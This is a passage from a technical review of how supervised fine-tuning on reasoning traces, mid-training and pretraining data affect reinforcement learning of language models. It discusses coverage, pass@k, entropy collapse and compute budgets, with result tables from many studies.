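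Even when coverage is poor, an algorithm that deliberately looks for informative responses can learn from a number of graded responses that does not depend on C. However, it may have to search through a vast number of candidates to find those responses. Where an automatic check makes grading easy, as in mathematics, this search is usually the tighter limit. Methods that simply sample from the current policy can need both more grading and more search when coverage is poor.

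### Why a low loss can hide poor coverage

The coefficient C describes the worst case, so one missing response can make it enormous. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues instead measure how common such gaps are. Let π be the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ the trained model. For a response y drawn from π,

Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

This is the share of responses that are at least N times rarer in the model than in the data, so a lower value means better coverage.

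The definition is useful because it relates to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a checker picks the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of a successful policy's responses is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to match that policy. They don't prove this for GRPO, and write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary there.

The training loss depends on the average of the log-ratio, while Cov_N depends on its extreme values, so a student with a lower loss can have worse coverage. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem 10% of the time and otherwise always writes the same wrong solution. Student A writes the wrong solution 99.99% of the time and the correct one 0.01% of the time. Student B writes nonsense half of the time and otherwise imitates the teacher perfectly, so it is correct 5% of the time. Student A's loss is lower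 by about 0.1, but in 100 attempts it has a 1% chance of finding the correct solution, compared with 99% for student B.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The models' divergence from the data fell throughout training, while their coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than divergence did when N was large.

A high loss can be just as misleading. Small errors on each token add up over a long response. Under a standard bound, an average divergence of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens means that about e¹⁰⁰ samples are required to come within ten percentage points of the teacher. In the experiments, divergence grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not deteriorate. The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* explains this by showing that next-token training tends to improve coverage faster than it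 improves the loss, provided that the data contain good responses to the relevant problems. Imitation is therefore a sound way to widen coverage, but a developer can't judge the result from the loss alone.

### Whether traces add solutions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The RL-trained versions solved more problems with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL-trained version.

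Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model rarely solved. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The advantage also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

Unlike RL, distillation from a stronger teacher raised pass@k at large k as well as small k, so the students could solve problems that their base models almost never solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while the RL methods they tested only made existing ones more likely.

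Researchers have since disagreed about what the teacher adds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares a base model with two students. One is DeepSeek's public model, trained on 800,000 responses from R1. The other was trained only on a teacher's responses to questions that the base model could already answer in some of its samples. The paper concludes that distillation extends what a model can solve by adding knowledge, not reasoning patterns. But limiting the second student to those questions also removed the hardest ones from its training, along with any methods that only hard questions require.

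*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) puts more emphasis on reasoning habits. Training on a small number of teacher examples produced a better model than RL did from the same base model. The model trained on these examples tried several approaches more often and kept better track of its reasoning. Changed habits are the more likely explanation for the improvement, because a small set of examples can't contain much new knowledge.

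RL on suitable problems can also extend the range of problems a model solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues this against Yue and colleagues. It uses pass@k at large k to judge how difficult each problem is for the model being trained.

The clearest evidence comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), in which the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on ten billion tokens of synthetic word problems, each needing two to ten arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of this length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% if it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model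 could solve only occasionally.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much prior exposure to a setting a model needs for RL to work there. They moved the same arithmetic to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school. When simple two-operation examples from the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

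*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly examines how traces affect variety, using chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on puzzles. One version of the fine-tuning data contained only the solution. The other also included a reasoning trace before the solution, made up of several possible continuations sampled from a pretrained model. Training on solutions alone raised pass@1 at every size, but the gain in pass@16 shrank as models got larger. Adding traces gave the larger models a higher pass@16, especially on hard puzzles.

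Shen and colleagues then tracked how RL changed the probability of individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. As in Qu's experiment with Gemma, a solution that RL appears to discover may be one the model could already produce before RL, but too rarely for the test to detect.

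### Reasoning data in pretraining and mid-training

Two larger studies moved the preparation to well before SFT. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained eight-billion-parameter models from scratch at NVIDIA, each on one trillion tokens. Reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens for some models, while the baseline was trained only on the general corpus. They then put the baseline and one of the models trained on reasoning data through the same SFT and RL.

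After RL, the model with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 56.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the baseline. The paper reports this difference of about 19 percentage points as a 19% gain. The difference was largest on AIME 2024 (45.2% compared with 12.3%), but it was almost as large on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (72.9% compared with 41.1%), so the model seems to have learned more from the reasoning data than how to reason.

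Akter and colleagues also gave the baseline twice as much SFT. Its average score before RL rose to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model with reasoning data in pretraining. They conclude that SFT cannot make up for the missing data, but the test is too limited to show this. The other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and doubling a set of 4.8 million SFT samples may not come close to that amount.

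The best kind of data depended on the stage. In pretraining, a large and varied set gave an average score nine points higher than a small set of long, carefully selected traces. In SFT, the small set was better by more than 13 points, and doubling the amount of varied data of uneven quality lowered mathematics scores by about five. Adding the small set to the large one in pretraining made no difference straight after pretraining, but gave a lead of four points after SFT.

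In IBM's *PRISM* study, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven finished base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. Mid-training raised the average mathematics score of IBM's own Granite-3.3-8B from 9.0% to 48.8% before any RL. After RL, the base model without mid-training scored about 37 points lower than the mid-trained model in mathematics, 14 points lower in code and 5 points lower in science.

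RL alone left Granite, Llama and Mistral models near zero on AIME. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H made some progress without mid-training, which Runwal and colleagues attribute to stronger mathematics in its pretraining data. This fits the coverage account, since RL alone worked best on the model that began with the most mathematical ability.

However, the choice of problems put the base models at a disadvantage. To select mathematics problems for RL, the researchers ran the mid-trained Granite model 16 times on each candidate and kept those it solved exactly once. They used the same problems for RL on the base models. A base model will often fail to solve such problems, so most groups of rollouts would have provided no training signal. Easier problems might have let the base models improve much more. The results show that mid-training makes hard problems usable for RL, but they probably overstate how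 badly RL does without it.

IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, a summary for general readers, states that the full process scored 29 to 42 points higher than RL alone. In the paper, 29 to 42 is the average score that the models reached, from a starting point below 12. The summary does give a useful breakdown of pass rates on MATH500:

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After RL |
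|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Most of Granite's improvement came from mid-training. Nemotron-H got slightly worse during mid-training, and its responses became about four times as long. It then gained more than 21 points from RL.

The subjects covered in mid-training also limited what RL could achieve. Models whose mid-training included science data scored 17 to 28 points higher on GPQA-Diamond after RL than models mid-trained only on mathematics and code. Changing the mix of subjects in RL itself moved the average by less than two points.

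### Preparation for an agent task

An agent must investigate a problem over many steps and report its findings in a form a grader can read, and a base model may fail at either. To test this, Sun, Shi and He (2026), in *TRACE*, built a simulator of online advertising campaigns. The simulator introduces a hidden fault, such as a spending cap or a worn-out advertisement, and generates the resulting sales data. The agent searches the data with Python and SQL, a database query language. It must name the cause and, for some faults, the exact group of customers or placements affected. Because the simulator records the true cause, software can grade every answer.

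Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B with RL alone, with SFT alone, and with SFT followed by RL. The SFT set contained 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8. For difficult cases, they gave Claude hints and later deleted them, much as in STaR.

| Training | Fully correct | Readable answers | Correct when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| RL alone | 0.434 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
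| SFT alone | 0.637 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.757 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The last model beat every untrained model in the test, including Claude Opus 5 at 0.686. Much of the benefit of SFT came from teaching the answer format. After RL alone, the grader could read only 68% of the answers. About 64% of those were fully correct, the same share as for SFT alone. The readable answers may have come from easier cases, so this doesn't prove that the two models were equally good at diagnosis, but it suggests that a few examples of the answer format could have closed much of the gap between them.

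Format does not explain the gain on the hardest cases, in which the agent had to identify two properties of the affected group, such as a country and a type of device. RL alone solved 3% of these and SFT alone 4%, but SFT followed by RL solved 27%. This gain also depended on a reward bonus for complete answers. When RL after SFT gave only partial credit, the model solved none of these cases, and its overall score fell below that of SFT alone.

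RL also made the agent worse at recognising when nothing was wrong. On cases without a fault, accuracy fell from 0.76 after SFT to 0.49 after RL. Only 20 of the 235 test cases were of this kind, so the drop had little effect on the overall score.

### Adding thoughts to ordinary text

Successful traces are hard to collect, while ordinary text is plentiful but usually leaves out the reasoning behind it. Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* describes a way to add that missing reasoning. A language model first inserts short thoughts into passages of pretraining text. The model in training, Llama-3-8B, then learns from half of these passages by SFT. For the other half, it gets the beginning of a passage, writes its own thoughts and predicts what follows. Another model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real continuation closely enough, and 0 otherwise.

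After ordinary RL on mathematics, a model with both stages of this preparation averaged 38.4% on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The base model averaged 12.0% after RL without this preparation. SFT on the added thoughts accounted for most of the difference, since a model with only that stage reached 33.5%.

Facebook Research also compares the two stages by the number of tokens they use. Extending SFT from 7.8 to 10.5 billion tokens raised the final average from 33.5% to 34.8%. Adding the RL stage instead gave 37.9% with a total of 8.7 billion tokens. This is a good result for a developer who is short of text, but less clearly so for one who is short of computing power, because RL has to generate new text and run the judge at every step, and token counts don't measure the computation this takes.

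In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) question whether the RL stage is needed. They tested two related methods, which reward a model for reasoning that helps it predict the next token or the next sentence. Earlier studies had mostly compared such methods with SFT on text that lacked reasoning, and that training can weaken a model's tendency to reason at length. Those studies lacked a comparison with SFT on a mixture of that text and long reasoning traces.

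The researchers prepared five versions of a base model with 30 billion parameters and gave each the same RL. For text, they used 421,000 brief solutions from a mathematics forum. They also used 152,000 long traces generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems.

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 48.9% | 59.0% |
| Brief solutions, then long traces | 48.5% | 51.7% |
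| Long traces, then RL on the next token | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Long traces, then RL on the next sentence | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| Brief solutions and long traces mixed | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The mixture finished first despite starting far behind. Each of the two RL methods used more than 60 times as much computing time as SFT. The mixture's lead over next-token RL is only three points, and the two tied on AIME 2024, so the reduction in computing time is the stronger result.

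Tang and colleagues attribute the poor initial score to a conflict between the brief and long solution formats the model had learned. RL soon corrected the model's output. Training on the two kinds of data one after the other avoided the conflict, but the second stage partly erased what the model had learned in the first.

The next-token method also rewarded less reasoning than its designers intended. It trains on tokens the model is uncertain about, but the model could already predict nearly half of these without reasoning. The model's traces shrank to a few short templates. When the researchers changed the training to keep the traces long and varied, the results after RL were slightly worse. Adding either RL method after the mixed SFT did not improve results.

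These results show that *Thinking Mid-training* still needs SFT on a mixture of the original text and full reasoning traces as a baseline. They do not refute the paper, which starts with SFT on added thoughts and has a judge compare whole continuations.

### Dividing compute between preparation and RL

Most of these experiments added preparation without taking anything away from RL. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose, and Zhang and colleagues tested that choice with their synthetic word problems. They used problems with 11 to 14 operations for both stages and gave RL 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the budget. To compare costs, they converted RL into an equivalent number of training tokens:

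T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

Here N is the number of RL problems, r is the number of rollouts per problem, and L is the length of a rollout in tokens. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, RL on one problem takes as much compute as training on about 20,000 tokens of worked solutions.

On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training with little or no RL did best, and a 20% RL share gave the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, an 80% RL share did best on both pass@1 and pass@128. Combining mid-training with RL still beat RL alone on these problems by 10.8%. Worked solutions taught the model to handle problems like those it had seen, and longer RL helped it apply the same steps to longer problems.

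The chess study divided compute between pretraining and RL and kept the SFT stage fixed, so it applies to preparation only by analogy. With a small compute budget, Shen and colleagues got the best pass@1 by using nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% in their smallest comparison model. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

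Longer preparation eventually brings smaller gains. Runwal and colleagues varied the length of mid-training for a three-billion-parameter Granite model. The first 10.5 billion tokens raised its mathematics average from 26.3% to 40.2%, and the next five billion raised it to 42.1%. Doubling the total to 31.5 billion added only 0.3 points, while the code average fell from 9.0% to 7.6%. However, they measured these scores before RL, and the results from Tang and colleagues show that such scores can be poor predictors of performance after RL.

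The results of the two fixed-budget studies differ on hard problems when the model gets many attempts. More RL raised pass@128 on the synthetic problems. In chess, it did little to improve pass@16 for the larger models, and more pretraining often worked better. The choice of problems may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on problems just beyond the model's ability and tested on longer ones built from the same steps. The chess puzzles ranged widely in difficulty, and on the hard ones RL often made a wrong move more likely. A large RL budget is therefore more useful when the model already knows the individual steps and sometimes combines them correctly. If the model usually chooses a wrong approach, it probably needs more or better preparation first.

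## How imitation narrows later exploration

Training on traces gives RL more correct rollouts to reward, but it also makes solutions other than the demonstrated ones less likely, because the probabilities of a policy's possible outputs sum to one. RL may then never sample one of these other solutions on a problem that needs it. Researchers have looked for this narrowing in token entropy, in pass@k at large k, and in the reward a model reaches after RL. The fall in entropy is well established, but pass@k falls in only some experiments, and the evidence on final reward is mixed.

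### How SFT makes other solutions rarer

At each position in a trace, SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated token and lowers that of the others. Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, notes that with a single trace, the loss is lowest when the policy gives every demonstrated token a probability of 1. The entropy at those positions is then zero. With several different solutions to a problem, the lowest-loss policy divides its probability where the solutions diverge, so the entropy there stays above zero.

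An example with invented numbers shows how this can harm RL. A model has two strategies, A and B. In a set of 100 problems, A always solves 80 and B always solves the other 20. At first the model uses each strategy in 1% of its attempts, and all its other attempts fail. SFT on traces of A only then raises A to 60% of attempts and cuts B to 0.01%.

| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of strategy A | 1% | 60% |
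| Probability of strategy B | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 48% |
| Average pass@64 | 47% | 80% |
| Average pass@1,024 | practically 100% | 82% |
| Groups of 16 rollouts that include B | 15% | 0.16% |

Most tests would show a large improvement. Even pass@64 rises, because the gain on A's 80 problems outweighs the loss on B's 20. The original model does better only with more than about 160 attempts per problem.

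When RL starts, nearly every group on A's problems contains both right and wrong rollouts, so RL strengthens A. On B's problems, B appears in about one group in 625, compared with one in seven before SFT. Every rollout in the other groups fails, so those groups provide no training signal, and the model does not learn that A fails on these problems. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, the updates that strengthen A on its own problems may also make the model more likely to use A on B's problems.

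The harm depends on how far B's probability falls. If SFT had reduced the probability of every response except A by the same proportion, B would have dropped only to 0.4%, and 6% of groups would still include it. A steeper fall is possible because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose B departs from A at five tokens, and SFT multiplies the probability of each by 0.4. B then becomes about 100 times rarer, since 0.4⁵ is roughly 0.01.

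### Entropy before and during RL

Setlur and colleagues measured how SFT affected entropy on their set of 1,000 hard problems, each of which their Llama model had failed in 512 attempts. After SFT on one of the model's own correct traces per problem, entropy dropped sharply, and it kept falling during RL, to as little as 0.01. Entropy stayed much higher when they ran RL on the same model without SFT. The SFT stage improved pass@1 after RL, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 RL steps. They conclude that RL mostly sharpened what the model could already produce after SFT.

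At an average entropy of 0.01 nats per token, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, but the entropies of successive tokens add up. Over a response of 10,000 tokens they total 100 nats, the entropy of a choice among about 10⁴³ equally likely responses. Rollouts from such a policy will still differ, though perhaps only in wording.

RL lowers entropy without any help from SFT. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, applied three RL algorithms to eleven open models from four families. Entropy fell almost immediately and then continued towards zero, while scores on held-out problems rose. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, 73% of the entropy was gone and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple formula fits the relation well:

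R = −a·e^H + b

In the equation R = b − ae^H, R is the score, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. When the entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the score is b − a. A policy with entropy H can therefore still gain a(e^H − 1).

For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, a policy with an entropy of 0.5 scores 0.41 and can gain another 0.19 before it reaches the limit of 0.60. A policy with an entropy of 0.05 scores 0.58 and can gain only about 0.015. The formula therefore predicts that RL will add less when entropy starts low, but that both policies will end at 0.60. SFT could also change a and b, but the eleven fits don't show how, because all of them started from base models.

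Clipping in PPO and GRPO causes some of the fall in entropy during RL. It stops an update from pushing a token's probability much beyond a set ratio to its old value. With an upper ratio of 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to about 60% in one round of updates, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. Low entropy at the end of RL is therefore weak evidence about SFT unless the experiment includes a run without SFT, as Setlur and colleagues' experiment did.

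Lower entropy can cause problems besides lost exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose entropy fell furthest during RL also had the worst match between confidence and accuracy.

### How much a group of rollouts can teach

Aphale and Liu (2026) directly test longer imitation in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They measure the learning signal in a group of rollouts by the variance of their rewards, which is zero when all succeed or all fail.

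Suppose a group has g rollouts and a share m of them is correct. Since each reward is 1 or 0, the variance within the group is m(1 − m), or m − m². If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the average of m is p. The average of m² is p² plus the variance of m, which is p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected signal:

p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

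For groups of eight, the signal is 0.219 at a success rate of 50%, 0.133 at 18.7% and 0.017 at 2%.

Aphale and Liu also calculate the success rate below which most groups carry no signal. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of g rollouts is uniform (all succeed or all fail) with probability (1 − p)^g + p^g. Setting this equal to one half gives a threshold of 0.083 for groups of eight and 0.042 for groups of 16. The threshold is close to 0.69/g, so doubling the number of rollouts roughly halves it.

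The share of uniform groups rises gradually around this point as the success rate falls. With groups of eight, it is 47% at a success rate of 9% and 54% at 7.5%. The formula applies to a single problem, so using the average success rate for a set of problems overstates the signal. For example, a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest averages 10% but produces no mixed groups.

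### Longer SFT and worse RL

Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with short reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints at several points from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data and trained each one with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using groups of eight. They repeated everything with three random seeds and tested on 40 programming problems. In the table, the peak is the best result from the regular tests during RL, which used 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a separate test with 128 samples.

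| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before RL had the worst peak during RL in every seed, so pass@1 would have been a poor way to choose the starting point. The test with 128 samples supports the same conclusion but shows a much smaller difference. The models with the shortest and longest SFT end 4.4 points apart, compared with 32.5 points at the peak, and the best final result comes from 1.9 passes.

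The damage appeared only once RL began. Before RL, the narrowing was not visible in pass@k. Pass@10 was highest after the longest SFT, and pass@64 stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five checkpoints, so longer SFT had not removed solutions that 64 attempts could find.

Aphale and Liu describe a cycle in which long SFT makes the rollouts in a group alike, uniform groups provide no training signal, and the policy cannot recover without one. In one run that started from the longest SFT, pass@1 fell to 2.0% by step 200. At that pass rate, 85% of groups of eight rollouts are uniform.

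This explains why a model might stay at 2%, but not why it fell there from 18.7%, which is well above the threshold. Uniform groups leave the policy unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters, degraded the model further, but they did not test this. The policy was not completely stuck either, because its pass@10 rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

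All the Qwen checkpoints started RL at about twice the threshold, so a developer using it beforehand would have had no warning about any of them. Only the longest-trained checkpoint fell below it, and that happened during RL. Aphale and Liu nevertheless write in the conference abstract that the threshold correctly classifies their two models before RL starts.

The other model was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before RL was 35% to 41%, and its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 as SFT increased from 1.0 to 5.8 passes. RL improved pass@10 slightly at every checkpoint, and final results ranged from 84.1% to 88.4%, with the lowest from the checkpoint with the least SFT. The drop in entropy did no visible harm to this model, which already solved the problems fairly often.

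Within the Qwen runs, entropy before RL had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the peak. But longer SFT changes many things at once, so the correlation does not show that entropy caused the result. With one seed, the checkpoint after 3.8 passes had higher entropy than those after 1.9 and 2.9 passes but did worse than both. The entropy measurement also covers only the position where the response begins, so it may reflect little of the variety of methods used later.

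Aphale and Liu tried to restore the entropy with label smoothing, and the result makes the gap in the explanation clearer. Label smoothing moves a small part of the SFT target from the demonstrated token to all other tokens in the vocabulary. With 5.8 passes of SFT, this produced a pass@1 of 60.0% before RL, far above any other checkpoint, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during RL. At a success rate of 60%, the signal formula gives 0.21, close to its maximum, so a shortage of mixed groups cannot have started the collapse. Aphale and Liu point out that label smoothing adds probability to useless tokens as readily as to useful ones. They tried it with only one seed, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the result suggests that raising entropy need not restore useful variety.

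### Pass@k with and without SFT

If SFT causes the narrowing, RL that starts without SFT should widen what a model can solve. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). They pretrained the model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL on the same questions. SFT used one worked solution per question.

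On grade-school problems, RL applied after only four billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. From ten billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL.

RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL, constrains exploration. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the RL questions mostly refines them and finds few new ones. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that generalisation was weakest when the SFT problems included all of the RL problems.

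However, SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably before RL began, supplying most of the gain from SFT followed by RL. RL alone had more room to expand because it started lower. Both routes ended at about the same level, so SFT followed by RL did not leave the model able to solve fewer of these problems than RL alone.

On harder competition problems, RL alone improved the checkpoints by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT followed by RL. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining let RL alone match SFT, whereas a model four times as large gained no more from RL than the small one. A model pretrained on more relevant material needs less imitation before RL.

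The claim that sharpening appears only after SFT conflicts with the experiments of Yue and colleagues. They ran RL directly on base models and still saw the base models overtake the RL-trained versions at large k, so sharpening does not require a separate SFT stage. One possible reason for the conflict is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while Yue and colleagues often saw the base model overtake the RL-trained one at higher values. Another is that commercial base models have trained on far more text, including many worked solutions, so they may be closer to a post-SFT model when RL starts.

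RL alone was also unreliable on the earliest checkpoints. The companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the reported results for these checkpoints are the best of four seeds. With an unfavourable seed, pass@1 hardly moved and pass@32 got worse, although the training reward looked almost the same. The problem disappeared after about ten billion tokens of pretraining.

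SFT does not always reduce pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that it rose after distillation from a stronger teacher. Setlur and colleagues found a drop in pass@64, but it occurred during RL, after SFT on the model's own successful traces. Those traces could make rare solutions common but could not introduce methods from another model.

Bansal and colleagues also provide evidence on whether uniform groups limit what RL can achieve. They compared groups of five rollouts with groups of 64 on questions that the model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. At a success rate of 12.5% or less, more than half of groups of five are uniform, while groups of 64 are mostly mixed unless the success rate is below about 1%. Yet both group sizes led to similar final accuracy, and the small groups often needed less computation. Uniform groups therefore wasted rollouts on these questions without lowering final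 accuracy. The outcome could be worse when a useful solution is as rare as strategy B in the toy example.

### Whether narrowing lowers the final reward

A developer may accept lower entropy, and even a lower pass@64, if the final model answers more questions correctly. Setlur and colleagues found that SFT followed by RL reduced entropy but still outperformed RL alone and the other existing methods they tested. A method that starts RL partway through a trace, without training the model to imitate it, performed better still.

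Shen compared starting points with very different entropies, using a 72-billion-parameter teacher to train three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on geometry problems with diagrams. One copy learned by on-policy distillation. The other two learned by SFT on the teacher's correct answers, one with a task instruction in the prompt and one without. All three then went through nearly identical RL.

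| Preparation | Entropy during RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL | Best accuracy during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.067 to 0.16 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| SFT with instruction | 0.015 to 0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 53.8% |
| SFT without instruction | 0.015 to 0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% | 53.1% |

The model trained with on-policy distillation began RL with roughly five to eight times the entropy of SFT, and its entropy stayed higher throughout the recorded training. It also had the highest pass@16 before RL, but only its lead over SFT with the instruction was clearly larger than chance. After RL, the three models were nearly equal in both pass@16 and accuracy. Pass@16 even rose during RL for the two low-entropy models. All the models scored within 1.2 points of each other at pass@16 on a different set of visual problems, both before and after RL.

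The result is evidence against using entropy to predict reward, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. Other published methods for this model and task reach 53.2% to 54.7%, so there was little room for any preparation to stand out. Shen did not repeat the training with independent seeds. Distillation also used all 2,101 training problems, while SFT used only the 807 that the teacher solved within four attempts, so the higher entropy may come partly from the harder problems rather than the method.

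Comparisons of RL algorithms also support this. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested several methods on 3B and 7B models and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by score. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding. The best 7B model by that measure scored 77.2%, but two others had a higher pass@64. The paper calls global entropy "an ambiguous diagnostic" and advises against maximising it.

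Evidence also suggests that protecting entropy can help. Cui, Zhang and colleagues designed two RL methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the updates that reduce entropy most. According to *Recipe*, in the documentation for the open-source RL library verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7B model and 6.4% on a 32B model. The larger model gained about 15% on each of two sets of AIME problems. However, both methods change RL, and all the runs began without a new SFT stage, so the results do not show how much losing entropy during SFT would hurt performance.

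Protecting entropy doesn't always prevent failure either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and only 1% of them still contained an answer in the required format. Almost every rollout then failed, so in most updates the model had no difference in reward to learn from, and its accuracy stayed near zero. Aphale and Liu describe the same trap, but here it began with responses growing too long.

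*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports cases in which SFT improved a model's scores, but RL then produced substantially worse results than RL on the base model. SFT can therefore do more harm than good, but these cases do not show that lost entropy is the reason.

### Small trace sets and repeated passes

Much of the evidence for narrowing comes from SFT on few traces, often with many passes over them. Setlur and colleagues used only one trace per problem, and they started from a model trained for five passes over another model's traces. They expect a larger set of traces to reduce the loss of entropy but take more computation to collect. They also warn against simply stopping SFT early, because an undertrained model may explore at random.

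Bansal and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of solutions per question. When they trained on all the solutions in their dataset, about 23 per question, SFT alone had a better pass@8 and pass@32 than either RL alone or the same SFT followed by RL, though SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Training on varied traces therefore made the model's solutions more varied, and RL then reduced that variety while improving single-attempt accuracy. The larger set also contained more training text, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

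Repeated passes do separate damage. Shen trained two models with the same SFT recipe, one for 100 steps and one for 200. On visual problems outside the training task, the 100-step model scored 2.1 points above the original model, and the 200-step model scored 9.5 points below it. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered their models' scores by 4 to 8 points on tests unrelated to mathematics, while RL left those scores almost unchanged. Their SFT ran for five passes, and a shorter run might have preserved more of the models' original performance.

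The order of the stages may matter too. Bansal and colleagues computed an SFT update and an RL update from the same parameters at every step and averaged the two. Among methods with one solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and left general abilities intact, though pass@1 was lower than with SFT or RL alone. The model imitated the same kind of traces as before, so some of the narrowing seems to come from finishing imitation before exploration starts.

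None of these experiments varied the number of traces and passes independently while holding total SFT updates fixed. Until one does, the results of Setlur and colleagues and of Aphale and Liu are better evidence about small, repeated trace sets than about the millions of varied traces in recipes such as NVIDIA's.

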